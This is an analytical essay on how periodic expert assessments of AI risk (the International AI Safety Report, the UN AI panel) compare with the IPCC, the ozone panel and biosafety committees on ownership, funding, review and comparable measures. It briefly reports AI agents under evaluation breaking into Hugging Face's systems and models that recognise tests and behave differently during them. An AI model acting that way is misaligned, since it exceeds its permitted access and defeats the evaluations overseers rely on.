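# Designing periodic expert assessments of AI risk that stay useful across decades

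## What periodic expert assessments are and which ones are compared here

A periodic expert assessment is a report in which a panel of specialists reviews the evidence on a risk and tells governments what researchers know, what they dispute and what has changed since the panel last reported. Governments have relied on such reports for the ozone layer and the climate since about 1990. They now have two series on artificial intelligence: the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the reports of a 40-member scientific panel that the United Nations appointed in February 2026. Anyone designing another such body, or deciding how far to trust the existing two, faces practical choices about ownership, questions, timing, people and wording. The older bodies have made most of the same choices, some of them many times. Here, an edition is a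 full report in a series, and an interval is the time between the publication of one edition and the next.

An assessment reviews existing research rather than doing its own, though in practice the distinction is not strict. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN panel, says that members work by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes itself in nearly the same words. Yet it also used new forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that collects and studies expert predictions, and new scenarios from the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries. A panel that finds a gap in the literature can ask others to fill it and then assess the result.

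Monitoring is continuous, whereas an assessment judges the evidence gathered by a stated date. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, maintain databases of AI incidents, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in its first report, counts among the ways to track how systems behave after release. A forecast states how likely a future event is. Assessments may contain forecasts, but they mostly cover existing evidence and can describe several possible futures without choosing one. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

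The boundary between assessment and policy advice matters most to governments. According to Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026), the UN panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", and the AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations either. The usual formula is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Under it, experts can report, as Bengio and colleagues do, that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) than from closed ones, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Governments then decide whether to restrict these releases.

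### From mandate to release

An assessment starts with a mandate, in which governments say what they want assessed and by whom. The governments at Bletchley gave the AI Safety Report its mandate. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures* added working rules: authors should state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and be open about their sources and contributors' interests.

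The next step is the outline, which fixes the questions. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments help define them. The 2026 AI Safety Report had a planning phase from February to July 2025 and, after wide consultation, narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The authors are then chosen. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report, which has a writing team of more than 30 people, with two lead writers and a lead for each chapter.

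During drafting, the authors set an evidence cut-off, the date after which they consider no new studies. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February, so its production lag, the time from cut-off to publication, was about two months, which is very short for a text of this size.

Outside review came in two rounds. Subject specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products are the subject of the report. These companies can catch errors that nobody else could, but they also have an interest in the wording. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer holds a veto.

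The bodies differ most in their approval procedures. IPCC member governments approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence with the authors present, which is called line-by-line approval. Neither AI body has such a step. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for the UN, an advisory council that could add footnotes of dissent, amend the language by a two-thirds majority and approve the final report. The resolution that the General Assembly adopted in August 2025 does not include such a council.

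The last step is release, which is usually timed to a political event. The AI Safety Report appeared in time for the India AI Impact Summit, and the UN panel's report came out just before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. A fixed date can leave less time for the earlier steps. The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It called its report preliminary and a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, which older bodies do before they publish.

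### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Researchers who study science advice judge assessments by their credibility, relevance and legitimacy. An assessment is credible if its evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound. It is relevant if its findings bear on a decision somebody faces and arrive while the decision is still open. It is legitimate if the people affected regard the process as fair and open to their concerns. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the tension between these qualities in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments grant legitimacy to bodies that respond to their priorities, but credibility depends on the freedom to present evidence that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages the science, while complete isolation from governments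 leaves policymakers with findings they cannot use.

A panel that admits only peer-reviewed papers gains credibility, because independent specialists have checked every study it cites. But the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that this rule excludes the most current information, which AI companies hold and do not publish. The panel may end up with a well-founded account of systems that developers have already replaced. The UK government's rules for the AI Safety Report let authors use high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves fast. The Carnegie Endowment saw a similar trade-off between broad participation and speed, and concluded that no single effort could meet all these needs and that several should complement one another. This is roughly what has happened, and Bengio and colleagues give the existence of the UN panel as one reason for their narrower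 scope.

A single report has to be sound and useful when it appears. A series meant to stay useful across decades must meet two more demands: later readers must be able to see what changed between editions and why, and the body producing it must be able to correct itself. Two statements from 2026 show how easily the first demand can go unmet. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a short brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that announcement, Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment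 that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The incident was new and important evidence, and it explains much of the change in tone. But the two documents also define loss of control differently. In the February report, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In the September brief, it means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, a condition that is easier to meet. The brief also does not predict severe loss of control. A reader comparing the two texts in 2045 will see that the answer changed in seven months, but will have to work out alone how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from the wording.

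Recurring assessments go wrong in four main ways. The most obvious is outdated evidence, where the text describes a situation that has changed by the time officials read it. Anchoring occurs when authors stay closer to an earlier figure or conclusion than the new evidence warrants. Composition drift occurs when a panel's judgements change because its members have changed, even though the evidence has not. Consensus pressure pushes members to sign a common statement that leaves out what some of them believe. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, replacing members reduces anchoring, because new members have no attachment to the old figures, but it also causes composition drift.

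### The bodies compared

The IPCC has assessed climate science for governments since 1988 and is the body with which the others are most often compared. Governments help define the questions and approve the summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence and the drafting. Oweke says that its cycle lasts six to seven years, which allows extensive review, and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Of the bodies compared here, the IPCC has the richest record of how estimates change between editions and of the time and compromises in wording that government approval requires.

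The Scientific Assessment Panel (the ozone panel) serves the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years based on current knowledge, so the panel writes for readers who have a decision to make. Scientists settle the text themselves, without line-by-line approval. The science panel's task stays narrow because one sister panel covers environmental effects and another covers technology and economics.

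The biosafety committees are a looser group. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health created a committee on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) in 1974. The government added the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise on research that others could misuse. At the World Health Organization (WHO), a committee dating from 1999 reviews research with live smallpox virus, which only two laboratories may hold. These committees are not typical assessments, since they recommend what to do, such as whether an experiment should go ahead or a journal should print a method. They are included because they have long worked with information that is dangerous to publish, which AI assessors constantly have to do but climate scientists rarely do.

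The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its mandate is to give governments a shared scientific picture of what these systems can do, what risks they bring and how to manage those risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues report that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback only. The chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, although the writing team as a whole has full discretion over the content. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other individual or the supporting governments. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition addressed,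 so the series already has a gap on these subjects after one edition.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) has a wider remit, covering the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country, currently Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel must give the General Assembly one summary report a year. It may also publish thematic briefs, which are interim updates that address a few questions between editions. Oweke notes that these briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the first edition covers seven domains, ranging from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety.

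The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) observes that people often compare the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the IPCC. The two differ in who controls the text. The AI panel had full discretion over the content of its report, and the UN staff who helped draft it answered to the panel on substance. The report represents a "broad consensus", so members don't have to endorse every point. The resolution contains little guidance on how to reach that consensus because, in Oweke's account, governments could not agree on detailed rules. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, one speaker at the appointment of the members urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

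The resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain, so the panel may not assess autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI. The panel interprets this limit broadly and also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military domain. This is a large gap in an assessment of AI risk, and readers who do not know about it could take the omission as a sign that these risks are low.

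UN approval has not settled the question of legitimacy either. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Half a year later, the United States objected to the appointment of the members, criticizing "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen them, as Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported. By the panel's own figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025.

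### The evidence dilemma

Both AI bodies base their case for assessment on what they call the evidence dilemma. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to judge. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The UN AI Panel stresses that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to decide. This agreement should not count as two independent findings, because Bengio and three other members of the UN panel (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) worked on the 2026 AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report when it sets out the dilemma.

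The dilemma is real, and the UN panel gives several reasons for it. Developers know their systems from the inside, while government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. Tests also become less useful as scores rise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave differently during it. Waiting solves only some of these problems. It helps where studies are slow, as with the effects of AI on employment, but another year of testing adds little if the model can tell that it is being tested or if the company doesn't share the results.

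The evidence is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities.

An assessment cannot remove the dilemma, and the months it takes to produce one add to the delay. But it can give governments a provisional judgement that marks the gaps in the evidence. Each section of the 2026 AI Safety Report lists such gaps, and the UN AI Panel names areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including how AI affects jobs and how much it helps non-state groups misuse biology. Experts who make judgements this early will sometimes be wrong, and more often than a climate panel that can draw on decades of measurements. A series on AI will therefore have to correct earlier editions routinely, and it needs a procedure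 for doing so before the first mistake is found.

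## Deciding who owns the assessment and how it survives political change

A panel can correct its earlier assessments only if someone keeps funding new ones. That depends on the owner, the institution that gives the mandate, approves the money and can end the work. Governments and researchers have tried or proposed five kinds of owner: a plenary of member governments, the body that runs a treaty, a series of summits with one state as host, a United Nations panel of individual experts, and a scientific society such as the foundation that runs NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference.

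| Owner | Who can stop the work | Who pays | Who has to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary of governments (IPCC) | Any member, by refusing to agree to the budget or the work plan | Governments that volunteer money, and states that host staff and meetings | Member governments, when they approve the summary, though no rule makes them act on it |
| Treaty body (ozone panel) | The parties together, by changing the treaty or refusing money | The parties, through the treaty's trust fund, and the experts' employers, who give their time | The parties, who must review their controls |
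| Summit series with a host state (International AI Safety Report) | The host government alone | Mainly the host government | Nobody |
| UN panel of individuals (UN AI Panel) | A majority of the General Assembly | The UN and its donors | The General Assembly receives a yearly summary, but no decision depends on it |
| Scientific society (NeurIPS, as proposed) | The society's board | Conference attendees and sponsors | Nobody |

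In the ozone case, the last column explains much of why the reports have kept coming for more than 35 years.

### The ozone treaty and its built-in reader

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, as printed in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, has required governments, rather than scientists, to review the ozone controls every four years since 1990. At least a year before each review, governments must convene panels of experts and set their terms of reference. The panels then have a year to report.

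The governments next decide whether to tighten the controls, by either adjustment or amendment. An adjustment speeds up the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers, and it binds every party automatically. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which takes effect only after enough parties have ratified it. Adjustments matter because they let governments respond to a new scientific finding by changing the law within months, without 198 separate ratifications.

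The early dates fit this sequence. The ozone panel reported in 1989, 1991, 1994 and 1998, and the parties changed the controls in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1999. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service for UN environmental talks, states in *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) that the parties added ten more chlorofluorocarbons and two other chemicals to the list of controlled substances in 1990, and methyl bromide and two further groups in 1992. The dates alone don't prove that the reports caused the decisions. Manufacturers were developing substitutes in the same years, which made each further cut cheaper, and the parties also amended the treaty in 1997, when no new report had appeared since 1994.

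The years without amendments are better evidence that the legal duty works. The parties adopted none between 1999 and 2016, yet the ozone panel kept reporting every four years because the treaty still required a review. An assessment that depended on political interest would probably have lapsed.

The treaty also allows a vote when consensus fails, but the parties have never held one. In July 2026 Megumi Seki, who heads the ozone secretariat, said she hoped they could fill a disputed committee without a vote, and they did so by acclamation. The parties may have avoided votes partly because a government that blocks a decision knows the others could outvote it.

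Article 6 has a weakness that matters for AI, because the parties decide what the panels study and their duty is to review existing controls. At the July meeting, Lesotho asked for further assessment of nitrous oxide, which it described as the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls. It withdrew the request that week but may try again. An AI panel that served a fixed list of regulated risks would also miss risks outside its list, and the consequences would be worse because new AI risks appear every year. The treaty doesn't guarantee funding either. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that, on current plans, the treaty's trust fund will fall below the required reserve by 2031.

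No AI treaty contains controls of this kind, so nobody can simply copy Article 6, but a law could serve part of the same purpose. For example, the European Union's AI Act obliges the European Commission to review parts of the law at regular intervals. Legislators could require each review to start from the latest international assessment, so that at least one institution would have to use an AI panel's work on a schedule.

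### How the IPCC nearly lost the right to spend its own money

The closest thing the IPCC has to an Article 6 review is the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of climate action under the Paris Agreement. The next one ends in 2028. But no rule requires the IPCC to report before it, and governments have been arguing since 2024 about whether the next three main reports should all appear in time. In 2026 that argument spread to the budget.

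At a meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in Bangkok in March, the secretariat reported that spending had exceeded contributions in both 2024 and 2025 and that, on the current path, the cash would run out by the end of 2028 (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026, *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). Saudi Arabia said at the meeting that putting off the question of dates could also leave the budget unapproved. In June, PINA, a Pacific news agency, quoted an IPCC official as saying that only 19 per cent of the approved 2026 budget had arrived.

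In October governments met in Addis Ababa and agreed on neither the dates nor the budget. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting reported a "serious funding crisis". *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported that scientists working on the next reports had written an open letter about the shortage. The session resumed online on 1 December and ended early on 4 December with a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise".

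The panel came within a month of having to shut down activities in January because governments had not agreed a budget. Money was short, but the panel could not use even the money it had. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) of 7 December quotes Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, who explained that the secretariat may not spend its existing funds without an agreed budget. Author meetings, panel sessions and the secretariat's daily work all depended on that agreement. Some countries objected to particular budget proposals because they thought the figures favoured one publication schedule over another.

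When the IPCC lost its largest donor in 2017, other governments replaced the money within a year. *IPCC Trust Fund Programme and Budget* (IPCC, 2025) lists every cash contribution since 1989. The United States has given 53.4 million Swiss francs of a total of 177.2 million, about 30%. In 2016 it gave nearly 2 million of the 4.4 million francs received, and in 2017 it gave nothing. The 2017 total was still slightly higher than the year before, because Britain, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and others gave more. In 2018 France pledged a further 4.7 million francs, to be paid over four years.

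The present gap looks harder to close. The United States gave 1.4 million francs in 2024 and nothing in the first half of 2025, when total income was 1.2 million francs and spending was 2.9 million. The sums are still small. e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, an article from just after the Bangkok meeting, puts the annual budget at about $9 million and the gap left by the United States at $2 million, which five or six countries could fill with less than half a million dollars each. Skea said then that he had no "existential angst" about the money, but by December, after the failure to agree a budget, he was calling the situation existential.

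Consensus gives every member the same power over the budget, whatever it pays. Saudi Arabia contributed 16,500 francs in cash between 1989 and June 2025, all before 2010, and its consent counted for as much as that of the United States. This rule is sensible because if power depended on contributions, a few rich countries would control the assessment and poorer ones would have little reason to trust it. But when a budget needs everyone's consent every year, a government can withhold its consent to gain leverage in any other dispute, and the more urgent the budget, the stronger its position if it is prepared to wait.

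Funding by consensus can work. Nearly 200 countries agreed on a core budget of 81.5 million euros for the UN climate convention for 2026 and 2027, a rise of 10%, as Abnett reported in *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget*. Many of the same governments were fighting over the IPCC at the time. The convention's budget covers two years, so its funding is at risk half as often as it would be with an annual budget. At the Bangkok meeting, the Netherlands suggested that the IPCC ask members for contributions on the UN's scale of assessments, which sets each country's share by its ability to pay. That would spread the cost more fairly, but any government could still veto the budget. A simpler fix would be a rule that last year's budget continues until governments agree on a new one, so that nobody could gain by stalling.

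The IPCC saved its budget in December through an online session, which weakened its claim to speak for all its members. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and time differences would keep them out, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten had managed to take part. The deal may also help only briefly. The IPCC announced in a press release that work on all planned reports could continue, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called the release "optimistic", even "misleading", in a remark reported by the French press and cited in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Early accounts suggested that the money covers work only up to the next session, in Singapore in March 2027.

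### An owner that decided the work was finished

The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee belonged to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which could make the committee's advice a condition of funding almost at once. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee. The NIH did so that autumn. In 1976 it issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. Any institution that took NIH money for such work had to follow them.

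The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, when it exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the containment required for many others. In the early 1980s it passed most of the remaining reviews to biosafety committees at the research institutions. By then laboratories had done a great deal of this work without the feared outbreaks, and tests had suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut.

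The committee moved on to gene therapy, and for years it reviewed trials that put genes into patients. In 1997 the NIH took away its power to approve these trials and left approval to the Food and Drug Administration, but the committee continued to discuss novel trials in public. In 2018 the heads of the two agencies, Francis Collins and Scott Gottlieb, argued that the risks of gene therapy were no longer unusual enough to need a separate review system. In April 2019 the NIH ended the review of individual trials and replaced the committee with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which advises on emerging biotechnologies in general.

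For laboratory work with recombinant DNA, there is a convincing case that the committee had succeeded and was no longer needed. It started with strict rules because nobody knew the risk, and the NIH loosened them as experience accumulated. By the end, local committees were handling work that had once required a national debate. If AI assessors ever show that a feared risk is small, governments should want them to reduce their scrutiny of it and move on.

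One could also argue that the country lost a standing body of expertise. The best evidence comes from 1999, when an 18-year-old patient, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in Pennsylvania. Investigators discovered that researchers running similar trials had not reported most serious adverse events to the NIH, although the guidelines required it. The NIH had reduced the committee's powers only two years earlier, but that can't fully explain the failure, because the committee still existed and the reporting rule was still in force. By 2018, the Food and Drug Administration also had its own experts and had approved its first gene therapies.

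The main loss in 2019 was public discussion of individual cases. The committee had debated proposed trials in open meetings, where other researchers and patients could learn from them, whereas the medicines regulator reviews them in confidence. AI companies already do most of their safety testing in private, so an AI body that handed its topics over to regulators would need to keep some public record of what the regulators find.

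The case also shows how much a committee can depend on a single owner. The NIH created the committee, enlarged its task, reduced its powers and then replaced it, each time by its own decision. It consulted the public and had defensible reasons, but an owner with worse reasons could have used the same procedure.

### Three proposals for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI before either of the present AI series existed. The paper argued that governments could not coordinate while they disagreed about the basic facts, so the commission would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and on how to manage them. It identified two main obstacles. There was little research on the risks of advanced AI, so a commission might have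 to encourage research as well as review it, and rival blocs of states might politicise the work. To limit politicisation, the paper proposed a narrow technical focus and members drawn from different geopolitical groups.

The IPCC's experience in 2026 suggests that keeping the text strictly technical does not fully protect an assessment from political disputes, since the panel's member governments were fighting over dates and money. An intergovernmental commission would have the widest legitimacy, but its founders would have to agree on the budget rule as carefully as on the science.

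In the 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues recommended two separate tracks to address the trade-off between broad participation and speed. The UN would lead a process involving its member states and covering many AI issues, while independent scientists would publish an annual report on the risks of advanced AI alone. The possible hosts they considered for the independent report were the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD, and scientific organisations such as the International Science Council. None is an obvious choice, because the institutes belong to governments, the OECD has mostly rich members, and a scientific organisation would first have to find the money.

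Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that researchers themselves should take the lead. The paper distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus on what it means. Many people do the first, and the International AI Safety Report does the second well, but no established process existed for the third. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS should fill that gap because it can bring the field together and has the reputation to speak for it. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in 2024, and it received over 25,000 papers in 2025. It already makes extensive use of OpenReview, an online platform for reviewing papers, which could let people who can't travel take part. The focus of the governmental summits, by contrast, changes with politics. At the British summit in 2023, US vice president Kamala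 Harris spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks. At the Paris summit in 2025, her successor, J.D. Vance, said he was there to discuss opportunity rather than safety.

A serious weakness of the plan, which Bommasani acknowledges, is that the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which also has a large presence among its attendees and some role in its leadership. The plan would manage this the way NeurIPS manages conflicts of interest in paper review. That seems too optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, but reassigning work within the conference would not remove its main sponsors' influence. Governments would also have no duty to respond to the result. NeurIPS would be a good place to find out what researchers agree on, perhaps through surveys and structured debates that an assessment panel could then use, but it would be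 a poor sole owner for a series that has to criticise its sponsors' products.

Bommasani and the Carnegie paper also disagree about how many bodies there should be. Bommasani accepts that parallel work is usually helpful, even when redundant, but argues that parallel attempts to form a consensus fragment it. The Carnegie paper calls for two independent bodies that coordinate. For a series meant to last decades, the case for two is stronger, because a single series can't be repaired after its only owner has closed it. Two assessments may confuse readers by using different definitions, but careful drafting can reduce that problem.

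### How exposed the two AI bodies are

The International AI Safety Report depends mainly on one government. The UK AI Security Institute provides its secretariat, and no treaty or law would prevent a future British government from ending that support in an ordinary spending review, without asking the other countries that nominate advisers. The summits give the report an audience and a release date, but they too continue only as long as some government wants to host the next one. The advantage of this arrangement is that no plenary can deadlock over the report, so the next edition will appear as long as the host pays and the chair and writers are willing.

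The UN AI Panel has a firmer mandate because the General Assembly can act by majority. The US objected to the panel's members in February 2026, but the Assembly appointed them anyway. At the IPCC, one determined objector might have blocked the appointments. A single hostile government can still withhold money, data and cooperation, which could considerably damage the reports when most of the leading AI companies are based in its country.

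The panel's working rules are a more immediate weakness. Both the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity have a plenary that decides on conflicts of interest, the approval of reports and how members make decisions. The resolution on the AI panel gives nobody this role. Tony Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations traces this gap to the negotiations, in which developing countries wanted a channel for governments to give the panel some administrative and governance guidance, and richer countries fiercely opposed it. The panel's 40 experts can write their own rules, which protects them from governments, but their successors could just as easily rewrite those rules. Agreed rules are meant to settle disputes like the one over some members' ties to technology companies. If that dispute grows, governments may reopen the question of a plenary on worse terms than they could have had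 at the start.

Support from the UN is also weaker than it looks. Governments wanted it limited to administration and logistics, and they chose to draw on the many UN agencies that work on AI rather than give the task to the UN's office for digital technology. Oweke describes these agencies as competing for shrinking donor funds. When cuts come, it may be unclear which agency is responsible for protecting the panel's staff.

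The AI Safety Report is more likely to stop suddenly, while the UN panel is more likely to survive but weaken, with fewer staff and more arguments about procedure. These different risks are an argument for keeping both. However, the two are less independent than the Carnegie paper proposed, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so a scandal or illness affecting him could harm both at once.

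### Outside review, and what to ask of an owner

An owner may also protect an assessment so well that nobody corrects its flawed procedures. The IPCC faced this problem in 2010, after critics found errors in its 2007 report. The best known was a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. A 12-member committee led by the economist Harold Shapiro reported within about six months.

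The review committee examined how the IPCC managed itself, checked its drafts and handled criticism, rather than redoing the climate science. Its recommendations included an executive committee that could act between plenary sessions, a limit of one assessment cycle for the most senior posts, a formal conflict-of-interest policy, and stricter checks that authors had dealt with reviewers' comments. In 2011 the IPCC set up an executive committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. The review committee could not impose anything, but the IPCC had asked for its advice in public and would have found it awkward to ignore.

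This is a good model except in its timing, since it took an embarrassing mistake to bring it about. The IPCC's rules call for a review of its principles and procedures every five years, but the members conduct it themselves. Templeton and Wilkins report that when the review came up in March 2026, delegates broadly agreed that the procedures were working well, then argued about how far the review should go, and finally postponed it to future sessions "as appropriate". The fixed date did not help because the reviewers were also the people with the most to argue about.

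Someone designing an AI assessment, or deciding whether to rely on one, can put four requirements to its owner:

- A law or treaty obliges a named authority to take some decision by a fixed date and to consider the latest edition first. The ozone panel has this. Neither AI body does.
- The budget covers at least one full edition and the start of the next, and the previous budget stays in force if the owner cannot agree on a new one. The IPCC would have avoided most of its December emergency with the second half of this rule alone.
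- Several funders share the cost, and the others could replace the largest of them within a year. The IPCC managed this in 2017. The AI Safety Report probably could not if Britain withdrew, so its supporters should line up a second host while the first is still willing.
- A body outside the owner's control, such as a group of science academies, reviews the procedures on a date set in the founding document. It publishes what it finds, and the owner has to answer in public.

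## Choosing questions and measures that can be compared across editions

Even a well-funded series of assessments can produce editions that readers can't compare. Suppose one edition counts the AI incidents that newspapers reported, and the next counts those that companies had to report to a regulator. If the number doubles, readers can't tell whether AI became more dangerous or a new law made companies disclose more. But measures that never change can become outdated. A panel that had fixed its list in 1990 might still be reporting how well computers play chess.

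The ozone panel and the IPCC have each kept a series comparable across editions for two decades or more. Both series have breaks, and a designer can learn as much from those as from the continuity.

### Ozone: a common unit and a fixed reference year

The Montreal Protocol controls nearly a hundred chemicals, which differ widely in how much ozone they destroy. To add them up, scientists weight each one by its ozone depletion potential, which is the ozone loss a kilogram of it causes divided by the loss a kilogram of CFC-11 causes. CFC-11, once common in refrigeration and foam, has a value of 1. The treaty gives HCFC-22, a later refrigerant, a value of 0.055, so a country that replaces 100 tonnes of CFC-11 with 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 cuts its weighted total from 100 to 5.5.

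Scientific estimates have changed since governments wrote these values into the treaty. Halon-1301, a fire-fighting gas, has a treaty value of 10, while recent assessments put it above 15. The ozone panel prints the treaty value and the newer estimate side by side, so governments can keep consistent accounts while scientists use the best current number.

A second measure, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine, describes the state of the atmosphere. It combines all the ozone-destroying gases into one figure:

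EESC(t) = Σ fᵢ × (Clᵢ + α × Brᵢ) × xᵢ(t − a)

For each gas *i*, x is its concentration near the ground, Cl and Br are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in a molecule, and f is the fraction of the gas that has broken down and released those atoms. The factor α, about 60 to 65, gives bromine more weight because a bromine atom destroys far more ozone than a chlorine atom. The time the air has taken to reach the stratosphere is a. The Weather Network's *Ozone layer crossed a significant milestone towards recovery in 2022* gives it as roughly three years at middle latitudes and 5.5 over the Antarctic. This is one reason US government scientists expected the gases to return to their 1980 levels by about 2049 at middle latitudes, but not until 2076 over the Antarctic.

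The reference year is 1980, before the ozone hole appeared. The hole also has a fixed definition. Kovac (2026) explains in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing, but extreme weather may* that it is the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units, and that 100 of those units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick.

The treaty's parties have also kept asking the same main question. For the 2006 edition, they requested an assessment of "the state of the ozone layer and its expected recovery", according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and added topical questions, for example about recent Antarctic ozone holes. Around the same time, some governments told the panel that they mainly wanted to hear what was new. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2006), the panel had already cut its report from 12 broad chapters in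 1998 to five focused ones in 2002. It was able to cut this much because the main question stayed the same.

As a result, anyone can line up the panel's projections for the Antarctic.

| Edition | When Antarctic ozone returns to its 1980 level | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | About 2050 | (first in this comparison) |
| 2006 | 2060 to 2075 | The authors allowed for the greater age of polar air and for higher future emissions |
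| 2010 | After mid-century, mostly 2045 to 2060 | Models now projected ozone itself, including the effects of greenhouse gases |
| 2014 | Soon after mid-century | Little change |
| 2018 | The 2060s | A new generation of model runs gave later dates |
| 2022 | Around 2066 | Newer models, with a result inside the 2018 range |

The largest jump came in 2006, and other work published that year agreed with it. Mongabay's *Ozone hole recovery slower than expected* (2006) describes a NASA-led model that put Antarctic recovery at about 2068, nearly 20 years later than scientists had believed. The date for middle latitudes slipped as well, by five years to 2049. edie's *Ozone recovery slows* explains that earlier estimates of future emissions had been too optimistic. In both cases readers could see that the date had changed because scientists had learned something, not because the panel had redefined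 recovery.

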